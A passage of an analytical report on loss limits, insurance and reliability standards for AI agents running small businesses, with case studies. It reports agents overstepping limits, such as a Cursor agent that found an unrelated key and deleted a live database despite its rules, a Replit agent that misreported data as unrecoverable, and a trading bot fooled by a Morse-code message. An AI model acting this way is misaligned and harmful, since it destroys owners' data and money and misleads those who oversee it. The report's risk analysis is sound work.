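Fraud can cause a similar loss. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a report that in May someone used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the Grok model transfer $200,000 in tokens. A cap on transfers would have limited both losses, but a better memory would not have prevented this one.

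### Two deleted databases

A spending limit does not prevent errors that an agent can make without spending money. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes how a programming agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system.

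When some login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software. It searched for a digital key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the test copy, but it held both the live database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old.

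The next day, a Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. He expected the billing problems to take weeks to sort out, and contacted lawyers. He did not give a dollar figure for the disruption, the rebuilding work or the billing problems.

He published his post before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway did recover it, though the weekend was still very expensive. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery.

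Crane may have been lucky. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026) that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and his complaint spread widely. A small shop owner might not get the same attention.

Crane says every Railway key had unlimited access, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this key could do far more than its job required. The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is good evidence that the agent had the rules, but weak evidence about why it ignored them, because the model wrote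 the explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what caused the action.

Ordinary precautions, such as a key with narrower permissions or a backup stored elsewhere, would have prevented the damage. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, and Railway has since extended this to deletions sent by other programs. Had that been in place, Crane could have undone the agent's mistake in a few minutes.

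A similar case came nine months earlier, in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent made by Replit. He had told it to change nothing, but it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) note in *Scheming in the wild* that the case first came to light on X, formerly Twitter, and that the attention forced Replit to update its agent. Replit's remedies included separating test databases from live ones. Lemkin's loss was small because he checked the agent's claim. An owner who relies on the agent's report of the damage might give up on data or money that is still recoverable.

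### A chatbot's promise

An agent can also commit a company to paying money by telling a customer something wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, but Moffatt didn't open it. Air Canada refused him the reduction.

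In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages over inaccurate information from its chatbot. According to Law360, the tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected that argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq reports that Moffatt claimed C$880 and received C$650.88 in damages. Business Law Today cautions that this wasn't a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

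Air Canada's chatbot only answered questions and pointed Moffatt to a refund form, so it was barely an agent, and a limit on its payouts would have made no difference. The airline could have avoided the error by having the chatbot quote the policy page word for word, and could have ended the dispute cheaply by paying Moffatt when he first complained.

The sum is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. A thousand customers in Moffatt's position would have been owed about $650,000. For a shop, plausible mistakes are the main danger. Moffatt won because he reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. A customer who spends an hour talking an agent into selling a car for $1 would probably find it much harder to show that he relied on the price in good faith.

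### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The largest loss of this kind predates AI agents. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used software that sent customers' orders to the stock market without a person approving each one. On 1 August 2012 it lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly four times its 2011 profit.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which fined Knight $12 million the following year, traced the loss to a software update. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that handled orders. The new code reused a switch that had activated an old trading function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When the market opened, that server kept sending out trades for customer orders that had already been filled. The system made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

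Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code, which they thought was at fault, from the seven servers that had it. This activated the old function there too. Abdelwahab writes that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an AI agent tends to keep going and can compound the mistake while trying to fix it. Knight's engineers, under pressure, also compounded their mistake while trying to fix it.

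Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the mistaken trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. A program that stopped all trading at that limit would have ended the episode almost immediately. Knight could cancel only a few of the trades, and it survived by raising $400 million from a group of investors. It merged with another firm the next year.

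The software had handled orders for years without a disaster on this scale, but that record was weak evidence of its reliability once the update had changed what it did.

### What one case can teach an owner

Case reports are most useful for showing how a loss happens, and an owner can turn them into tests. Based on the Lobstar Wilde case, she could restart an agent halfway through a task and check whether it still has a correct record of what it owns. Based on the PocketOS case, she could leave a key with broad permissions in an unrelated file and see whether the agent uses it. She can run both tests without waiting for a real loss, and she knows how many times she has run each one.

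If the agent restarts once a week in normal use, then by the rule of three, it would take about 3,100 restarts without a severe error to show that this cause alone stays within the 5% standard. A computer could run them in a few days, but the test would not cover causes that nobody has reported yet.

Lobstar Wilde was wrong about what it owned, the Cursor agent was wrong about which system it was changing, and Knight's old function did not track which orders it had already filled. An independent check of these facts would have prevented all three losses, even with no improvement in the software's reasoning. In the database cases, written instructions did not stop the agents from doing what those instructions prohibited.

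PocketOS had given its agent no money, yet the agent put the whole business at risk. So an owner should estimate the worst loss from everything an agent can reach, including passwords it might find, rather than from its budget. Each case shows only that a loss can be at least that large. We can't tell from a handful of cases whether agents' losses are heavy-tailed, because people report the spectacular ones.

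Some losses also get almost no attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in agent to look into a connection error. The agent deleted the database and set up an empty one in its place. Nobody replied to the post. Larger companies may have reasons to keep similar losses private.

### Incident counts without a denominator

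The frequency of an error is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. Case reports include only some of the errors and don't count the chances. Crane knows that one programming task ended in disaster, but nobody publishes how many similar tasks the same agent finished that month without trouble. Several organisations now collect reports of AI incidents, and their totals have the same gap.

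The OECD's incident monitor draws its entries from news stories. One entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers a story about more than 300 incidents. Another counts job cuts at Barclays as an AI incident because the bank attributed them to more efficient work. A third covers a viral Reddit claim that a software company had laid off most of its developers. These may be reasonable things to track, but a total that counts every entry equally does not measure how often agents make costly errors.

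The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton, who compiles the roundup, places 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. He warns that these counts don't measure how often each kind of harm occurred. For example, some of the entries reflect his decision to look for older cases from Kosovo. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that databases built on news stories favour novel or emotive cases with large, measurable harm.

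Their own project, the Loss of Control Observatory, collects posts from X to try to avoid that bias. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that included a screenshot or a link to a chat. An AI model discarded about 95% of them, and a stronger one scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's wishes or concealed something. After they merged duplicates, 698 incidents scored 5 or more. Nearly three-quarters of these scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or fairly minor behaviour.

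The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over that period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the increase may reflect more misbehaviour, more use of agents, or more people posting good evidence. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the monthly count was lower in June, at 158 incidents, then rose to 306 in July, with 1,664 in the year so far.

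The Observatory considers its total an underestimate, because it counts only incidents that somebody noticed, recognised as important and posted on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of this year's posts came from software developers. In one incident, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harms were minor or easy to repair, which they attribute to agents working mainly with code and data that people can restore. A shop's agent works with payments, which are often harder to recover.

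The Observatory also excludes ordinary errors. It tracks AI systems that pursue goals their users don't share, and it instructs its scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Lobstar Wilde's transfer and the airline chatbot's answer were probably both ordinary errors. Even a perfect count by the Observatory would miss many of the losses that could close a shop.

The July count of 306 incidents is compatible both with agents that are far too dangerous for a small shop and with agents that are safe enough, because nobody knows how many consequential decisions the agents made or what share of severe errors reaches X. Suppose that all 306 incidents were severe errors. If the agents made 10 million consequential decisions that month, the error rate would be about one in 33,000, some 20 times too high for the invented shop's 5% standard of one in 700,000. If they made a billion,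 the rate would be one in 3.3 million, well within the standard. But if only one severe error in a hundred reaches X, the rate for a billion decisions would also be about one in 33,000.

Changes in the count are also a weak measure of safety, because the total can rise quickly while each use becomes safer. Trout and colleagues' insurance data suggest this pattern for AI in general but give no separate rate for agents that handle money.

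In 2025 the consulting firm EY, which sells advice on managing AI risk, surveyed 975 senior executives at large companies. Ninety-nine per cent said their company had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. These are the executives' own estimates, and they cover all uses of AI. The most common problem they named was breaking AI regulations, followed by biased outputs. The survey also can't separate steady losses from tail losses, because a company that lost $1 million through a thousand small errors would give the same answer as one that lost it in a single payment.

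Companies that process agents' actions could produce better figures. Railway receives every command to delete a volume, and since it introduced the 48-hour delay, it can see which deletions customers undo, so it could calculate near misses as a share of all deletions. To do this for agents, it would have to tell them apart from ordinary programs, which its system did not do in April, when it treated the Cursor agent's command like any other. Banks and payment companies could also count reversed transfers if they knew which customers had let an agent make the payment.

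## Loss limits and candidate reliability standards

A bank that can count the payments agents get wrong can also refuse to make the largest of them. People who think agents are nearly ready to work alone rely heavily on this. If a rule outside the agent caps the cost of any one mistake, the owner no longer has to show that severe errors almost never happen. She only needs an agent that makes money on average, which she can check with a few months of accounts.

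The argument for loss caps holds for any loss that a cap actually contains. Suppose the invented shop's agent makes two $6,000 errors a year, the break-even rate, and a cap limits each loss to $500. The yearly cost falls from $12,000 to $1,000, and the chance that such errors ever use up the $6,000 reserve is close to zero. The agent would have to make 24 of these errors a year to use up the shop's $12,000 annual surplus.

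### A $500 cap in the invented shop

The shop spends $12,000 a month on stock. Ten of its orders are larger than $500, and they total $9,000. The owner pays rent and wages by standing order, so a cap doesn't affect them.

With the simplest cap, the bank rejects any payment the agent makes above $500. The agent then has to split its ten large orders. If small orders cost 5% more, the shop pays an extra $450 a month, nearly half its surplus.

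Alternatively, the bank can hold each payment above $500 until the owner approves it. Checking an order against the delivery and the supplier's account details takes her fifteen minutes, so ten orders a month take two and a half hours, worth $62.50 at $25 an hour. If delays while she is busy lose the shop $200 of sales a month, it also loses $80 of gross profit at its 40% margin. Together, her time and the lost profit cost $1,710 a year, about 14% of the surplus.

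She could also cap payments by recipient. The agent could pay suppliers whose bank details she has confirmed by telephone, and at most $500 a month in total to everyone else. Confirming two new suppliers a month at half an hour each costs $300 a year. This stops most forged invoices, but the agent can still order far too much from a confirmed supplier.

The table compares these rules for an agent that makes one $6,000 payment error a year. It assumes that the owner misses one bad payment in ten and that one error in ten involves a supplier on her list.

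| Rule | Yearly cost of the rule | Average yearly loss from errors | Profit left | Chance of a $6,000 loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 63% |
| Bank refuses payments above $500 | $5,400 | $500 | $6,100 | None, unless the bill is split |
| Owner approves payments above $500 | $1,710 | $600 | $9,690 | About 10% |
| Approved suppliers only | $300 | $1,050 | $10,650 | About 10% |

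On average, the approval rule saves more than it costs only if the agent makes more than about one severe error every three years. An uninsured owner may keep the rule even with a better agent, because it also helps keep the shop open. Approval and the supplier list each leave a yearly risk of about 10%, twice the 5% ceiling. Using both would cut the risk to about 1%, if the owner is as likely to catch an over-order as a forged bill.

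A thief who knows about the flat cap can send twelve bills for $500. A monthly cap on total spending doesn't solve this. The shop's ordinary spending on stock is twice its reserve, so any cap that lets the shop trade also lets a thief empty the reserve. The newsroom vending machine had the same weakness, with an $80 limit on each order and only $1,000 to lose.

Other limits cover particular kinds of loss:

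- **Prepayment.** Payment links, which Anthropic added to its office shop, protect a business from a customer who orders something odd and never pays. They don't help if the price is too low, and prepayment works against the shop when the agent is the one paying a supplier in advance.
- **Reversible payments.** A two-day hold on payments to new recipients works like the 48-hour delay that Railway now applies to deleted databases. It prevents a loss only if somebody looks at the list within the two days.
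- **Backups.** A daily copy of the shop's records costs little, but the agent must not hold any key that can delete it.
- **Reserves.** At one severe error a year, the owner needs about $27,600 in cash to keep the chance of eventual ruin to 5%. Borrowing the extra $21,600 at 8% would cost $1,728 a year, about as much as the approval rule, without preventing a single loss.

### What spending limits miss

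A $500 cap would not have blocked two of the worst ideas in Anthropic's office shop. The illegal onion contract was for $260, and a week's pay for the security officer, at a rate below the minimum wage, would have been $400. Both carried legal risks that a bank can't detect from the size of the payment.

Contracts can also exceed a cap through repeated payments. If the agent signs a two-year cleaning contract at $450 a month, each payment is within the cap, but the shop owes $10,800, nearly twice its reserve. Promises don't involve a payment until the customer demands what the agent offered. A till can block sales below cost, which would stop the agent selling a car for $1, but no simple program can check everything the agent writes to customers about refunds, delivery dates or allergies. An agent can also cause a loss without any money to spend, as one did when PocketOS lost its database.

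Many small errors can do as much harm as one severe error. If the agent gets 1% of its 3,000 monthly decisions wrong at an average cost of $33, it loses the whole $1,000 surplus even if no payment comes near the cap. Most of the losses at Andon Labs' shop and café also built up in small amounts.

For contracts, hiring and borrowing, the owner can withhold authority from the agent instead of capping it. For example, the agent drafts a contract and the owner signs it. This takes little of her time when such decisions are rare, as they are in a small shop, but she still does part of the manager's job.

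Trout and colleagues describe a similar idea from security engineering, the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The hypothetical shop's agent does all three. It reads customers' emails, sees the bank account and sends payments, so an instruction hidden in an email could trigger a payment. The owner could have payments made by a separate program that never reads emails and accepts only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The email agent could still be fooled into filling in the wrong order, but it couldn't send money to a new account.

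### When approval becomes supervision

An owner who must approve the agent's ten largest stock orders each month before they take effect checks only one in 300 of its decisions, but those orders account for three-quarters of the money it spends on stock.

She can test how much the shop depends on her by going away for a month and having the bank refuse every payment it would normally send her for approval. In this example the agent would split its orders, pay $450 more and still make $550, so the shop would pass. If the shelves were empty by the second week, she had been managing the shop without noticing. Rules she sets once, such as the supplier list or a ban on signing contracts, don't make the shop supervised in this sense. Employers set similar rules for human managers.

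Losses recorded while an owner reviews an agent's payments can't be used as the agent's unsupervised record. If the owner stopped three forged bills last year, the accounts show no severe losses, but the agent would have caused at least three without her. She should count every payment she refused as an error by the agent before deciding whether it can work unsupervised.

### Profit and survival

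Limits reduce the size of losses, but the owner still needs a standard for the errors that remain. The most lenient candidate is profit after expected losses, which an agent meets if the shop's surplus is larger than the average yearly cost of the agent's errors. For the invented shop, that means fewer than two $6,000 errors a year, or any cheaper mix, such as one $6,000 error and eleven of $500. An owner can realistically test for this, since 18 months without a $6,000 error rule out a rate of two a year. The standard suits a chain of shops or an insured owner. It is far too weak for one uninsured shop, because an agent just inside the limit will almost certainly ruin the shop eventually.

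A ceiling on the chance of ruin suits the owner of a single shop, and a bank or landlord could apply it too. Showing that an agent meets a 5% yearly ceiling takes 58 clean shop-years, while a 5% ceiling on ever closing takes 12 if the owner leaves the surplus in the business. She can also meet the ceiling by holding more cash, since an agent that would fail in a shop with $6,000 in the bank can pass in one with $27,600. That is sensible for her because she can absorb the losses, but passing doesn't show that the agent is safe for anyone else.

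### The comparison with human managers

Human managers also pay forged invoices, and some steal. It seems unfair to bar an agent for errors that an owner would accept from a person, but it is hard to find out how often human managers make them.

Shrinkage is the stock retailers lose to shoplifting, staff theft and clerical mistakes. The National Retail Federation, an American trade group, put it at 1.6% of sales in its 2023 survey. For the invented shop that would be $3,840 a year, about the same average cost as a $6,000 error every nineteen months. But most shrinkage is a steady loss already included in the shop's ordinary costs, and an agent does little to stop shoplifters.

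Staff fraud resembles a tail loss more closely. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that the median case in its survey cost $145,000, and the examiners estimated that organisations lose about 5% of revenue to fraud. In the invented shop, 5% of revenue is $12,000 a year, its whole surplus. Neither figure transfers well to a small shop, since the median comes from cases that somebody thought worth investigating and the 5% is a professional guess. Still, a dishonest manager is a real risk, and an agent removes it because it has no use for the money, but the agent is gullible.

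According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new American businesses close within a year and about half within five. A further 5% yearly risk from the agent is small by comparison, but it adds to most of the ordinary risks, because the agent's shop can also run out of customers or lose its lease. If all of the agent's risk were additional, the share of shops surviving five years would fall from 50% to about 39%.

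None of these figures measures how often human managers make $6,000 errors. Suppose an owner knows from experience that her managers made one every four years. Showing that an agent does no worse would take 12 shop-years without such an error, and showing that it makes 20% fewer errors would take about 500 shop-years. A chain with records on its human managers could apply this standard, but a first-time owner couldn't.

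The answer also depends on wages. If a human manager would cost $36,000 a year more than the agent, the agent could make six additional severe errors a year and still be the cheaper choice. In the invented shop, though, hiring that manager would turn a $12,000 surplus into a $24,000 loss. Since the shop couldn't afford the manager, the agent's lower cost doesn't show that the shop should stay open.

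### What insurers cover

An insurer loses money if it underestimates an agent's risk, so one possible standard is that an insurer will cover the agent at an affordable price. The insurer would test the agent, and the owner would only need a quote.

Many firms' insurance currently covers AI agents by accident. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in policies that don't mention AI. Such cover is poor evidence that an agent is safe. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported mature controls over autonomous agents.

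Insurers are now excluding AI from their cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The form defines generative AI broadly enough to include a shop agent that writes emails. Trout and colleagues say that American regulators have so far approved over 80% of such forms.

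Some insurers sell the excluded cover separately. The largest dedicated policies pay up to $50 million, though Trout and colleagues call these products expensive, scarce and often narrow. In cyber insurance, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a firm with $5 million of cover may get only $500,000 for an AI claim. At the same ratio, a shop with $50,000 of cover would get $5,000, less than one forged invoice in these examples. The article adds that insurers wrote cyber policies with intruders in mind, so a policy may not pay when a firm's own agent deletes its records with a valid password, as at PocketOS.

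The owner of the invented shop would probably look first at the insurance for small and medium-sized firms that HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, announced in 2026. It covers lawsuits over injuries, property damage, and advertising that defames someone or breaches copyright or privacy. In one of HSB's examples, an employee of an appliance retailer uses a chatbot to write dishwasher installation instructions, which lead to a leak and extensive water damage. The announcement lists no cover for the shop's own losses, so the owner would still bear losses from a forged invoice, a giveaway or a year of bad pricing.

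Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including its false statements, to avoid paying thousands of claims at once. This protects insurers, but much of what goes wrong in a shop starts with a model error. Trout and colleagues concede that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell a model failure from a faulty setup. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the likely dispute, in which the business blames the developer and the developer blames how the business configured the agent. A shop without logs could pay for cover and still lose that dispute.

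The reliability an agent needs depends on the price of insurance. If the insurer charges $7,500 for each $6,000 error it expects in a year, the premium uses up the surplus at 1.6 expected errors a year. Buyers may want to pay much less. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover against generative AI risks. If the shop's ordinary insurance costs $2,000, an extra 10%, or $200, would cover only one such error in about 37 years. The agent would then have to be nearly twice as reliable as the 5% ceiling requires.

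Insurers don't have decades of claims on which to base such a price. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that cyber insurers faced the same shortage and began with scenarios, measures of exposure and stress tests. Zhu treats an agent's autonomy as a main factor in pricing because it affects both how often claims arise and how large they are. The same model is a much larger risk when it controls payments than when it drafts text for a person. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* says insurers look at what the agent has permission to do, what stands between it and a high-impact action, and whether the firm would notice abnormal behaviour. An owner with the payment rules described above could answer all three questions. One without documented controls may face restricted cover or much higher premiums, according to the law firm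 Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*.

An insurer's approval would be better evidence than most owners could collect alone, since the insurer loses money if it is wrong. But that evidence applies only to the losses the policy covers, and current policies exclude many of the losses that could put a shop out of business.

### Fixed failure rates by severity

Regulators of dangerous machinery set a maximum frequency for each class of harm, with lower limits for worse harms, regardless of whether a firm can afford an accident. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is the best-known example. For industrial safety systems, Rabanser and colleagues say the strictest level, SIL 4, requires a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. But IEC 61508, the standard that defines SIL 4, gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 for systems that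 act only when called on.

The hypothetical shop's agent makes 1,200 decisions a year that could each lose $6,000. At SIL 4 error rates, it would make between 0.012 and 0.12 severe errors a year. The 5% ceiling, 0.051 severe errors a year, is within that range. An owner with one shop and a small reserve therefore needs roughly the reliability that engineers require of the most critical industrial safety systems, even though a $6,000 loss is far less serious than an explosion. Showing that the agent meets SIL 4 rates would take between 25 and 250 shop-years without a severe error.

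Standards bodies, regulators or insurers could apply fixed rates. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires from electrical equipment. Electrical codes later required its kind of certification for many products. Trout and colleagues warn that standards for agents would have to change much faster than sprinkler standards did. A rich owner can't buy her way past a fixed rate, but the rate may be too strict for a chain and too loose for a shop that sells medicines.

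Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements rise with the agent's autonomy. They give no figures, but some follow from the 5% ceiling. If a person checks every risky decision and misses one severe error in ten, the agent can make 0.51 severe errors a year and the shop still meets the ceiling. A clean record of just under six shop-years would be enough to show that the agent is within this limit. If the reviewer is tired and misses half, the agent can make only 0.10 a year, and if nobody checks, 0.051. The requirement therefore also depends on how well people review.

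| Standard | Who could apply it | $6,000 errors allowed a year in the invented shop | Clean shop-years needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit after expected losses | Chains, insured owners | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5% yearly chance of ruin | Single owners, lenders | 0.051 | 58 |
| No worse than a human manager | Chains with records of their managers | 0.25, if managers make one every four years | 12 |
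| Insurable at an affordable price | Insurers | At most 1.6 | 1.9, or the insurer's own tests |
| SIL 4 failure rates | Regulators, standards bodies | 0.012 to 0.12 | 25 to 250 |

A single owner should start with the chance of ruin, since she most needs to avoid closing the shop. Her agent will then already meet the profit standard, which serves as a minimum, and the human comparison mainly helps her decide whether to hire someone instead.

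### Losses that fall on other people

The calculations so far count only money the owner loses, which isn't enough because a business can cause more harm than its owner can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a party in this position treats the harm as costing no more than what it owns. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 of assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

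Suppose the shop's agent gives wrong answers about allergens, creating a 1% chance each year of an injury that does $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $1,000 a year. If the shop is a limited company with only its $6,000 reserve, the owner's expected loss is $60 a year. A checking program that prevents the injury for $500 a year would save $500 a year overall, but the owner would lose $440 a year by buying it. A limit on the probability of ruin doesn't change this, because a $6,000 loss and a $600,000 loss both close the shop and so count the same.

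Shavell shows that people with few assets also have less reason to insure. Fairly priced insurance for the $100,000 injury would cost $1,000 a year, and $940 of that would cover losses the owner would never bear. In his model, cautious people with assets below a certain level buy no insurance, and people who care only about their average outcome never buy it. The owner can't avoid liability by blaming the software, since the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes that no jurisdiction treats agents as legal persons and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. But her liability helps a customer only if she can pay.

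The problem is smaller under the negligence rule, where a party that took reasonable care owes nothing. Taking care then removes the liability as well as making an accident less likely, so it may be worthwhile even for a firm that couldn't pay in full. If courts accepted a published list of checks as reasonable care for a shop agent, a poor owner would have a reason to follow it, though an owner with almost nothing to lose would still ignore it.

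Shavell compares several remedies, and each has a drawback when applied to agents. Governments could require owners to buy liability insurance, as they do for drivers. Owners will then take proper care if insurers can see how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, a fully insured owner has no reason to be careful. Shavell (2005) draws the same distinction in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Agents may be easier to inspect than people, because an insurer can read their logs, test them and check their payment rules.

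Governments could instead require a minimum amount of capital, but a rule that shops hold $100,000 would shut out owners who can easily pay the $1,000 a year of expected harm. They could also extend liability to a richer party that controls the risk, which for a shop agent might be the platform that runs it or the developer of the model. The platform is the better candidate because it can set spending limits and correct a fault in every shop at once. Direct safety rules also work where a regulator knows what to require, but firms that follow them still don't pay for the remaining harm, so too many risky businesses may open.

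### A specification for the shop

The owner wants to leave the agent alone for ordinary trading. She accepts a 5% yearly chance of closing and is willing to spend a quarter of the surplus, $3,000 a year, on the agent's mistakes. She begins with limits that the bank, the till or a simple program enforces:

- The agent can pay only suppliers she has confirmed, plus $500 a month to everybody else together.
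- No supplier receives more than $3,000 in a month, so one excessive order can cost at most half the reserve.
- All payments by the agent stop if the bank balance falls $2,000 below what sales and bills predict.
- The till refuses sales below cost, except for stock she has marked for clearance, and refunds larger than the original payment. Customers pay for special orders in advance.
- The agent can draft contracts, job offers, dismissals, loan applications and letters to officials, but she signs and sends them.
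- A daily backup sits with another company, under a password the agent doesn't have.

She then sets a maximum rate for each size of loss:

| Size of one loss | Most she accepts | Average yearly cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 20 a month, averaging $5 | $1,200 | She checks 300 random decisions a month and expects two errors; six or more is a warning |
| $50 to $500 | Five a year, averaging $200 | $1,000 | 15 months with no more than two |
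| $500 to $3,000 | One in four years, averaging $2,000 | $500 | 12 clean shop-years, pooled across shops |
| More than $3,000 | One in twenty years, averaging $6,000 | $300 | Tests of the limits, and 58 clean shop-years for everything else |

After losses from errors, $9,000 of the surplus remains. Confirming suppliers takes an hour a month and reading the agent's drafts takes another two, which at $25 an hour comes to $900 a year. That leaves about $8,100 for insurance and her living expenses.

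The limits make severe payment errors much easier to rule out. She can try 300 forbidden payments of different sizes, to different recipients and at different times of day. If the bank refuses them all, the rule of three puts the limits' failure rate at no more than 1%. An agent that attempted five severe payments a year would then cause at most about 0.05 severe losses a year. She can test the limits in an afternoon because they are a simple program, whereas testing the agent itself would take decades. This is the best argument for loss limits, and it holds for any loss that a program can recognise.

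It doesn't hold for what the agent tells people. No program will reliably catch a wrong answer about allergens or a promise the shop can't keep. For these errors she needs the record of many shops with the same model and similar rules, which only the platform can supply. A platform with 100 such shops collects 12 shop-years in about six weeks and 58 in seven months. If the platform doesn't publish its losses and rescues, she can't show that the agent meets her standard.

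She can give the agent autonomy in steps, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest when they propose minimum scores for moving an agent from a trial into normal use. For the first two months she approves all 100 risky decisions a month. Two hundred decisions without a severe error rule out only error rates above 1.5%, or more than one severe error a month, so this stage only removes bad agents. After that, the agent works within the limits and she approves orders above $500. She stops approving them when her own accounts and the platform's pooled record both meet the requirements in the table. When the model changes, she repeats the tests of the limits, sends the agent a fresh set of forged invoices and approves large orders again until the platform has a record for the new model. If models change every few months, she will spend much of each year at this middle stage, with the shop still supervised.

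Finally, she buys at least $100,000 of liability insurance so that a customer harmed by the agent can collect more than the shop's reserve. This is the only measure that protects customers, since the limits and the table protect her. If the shop can't find affordable cover, she should keep approving what the agent tells customers about safety, or stop selling the products that could hurt them.
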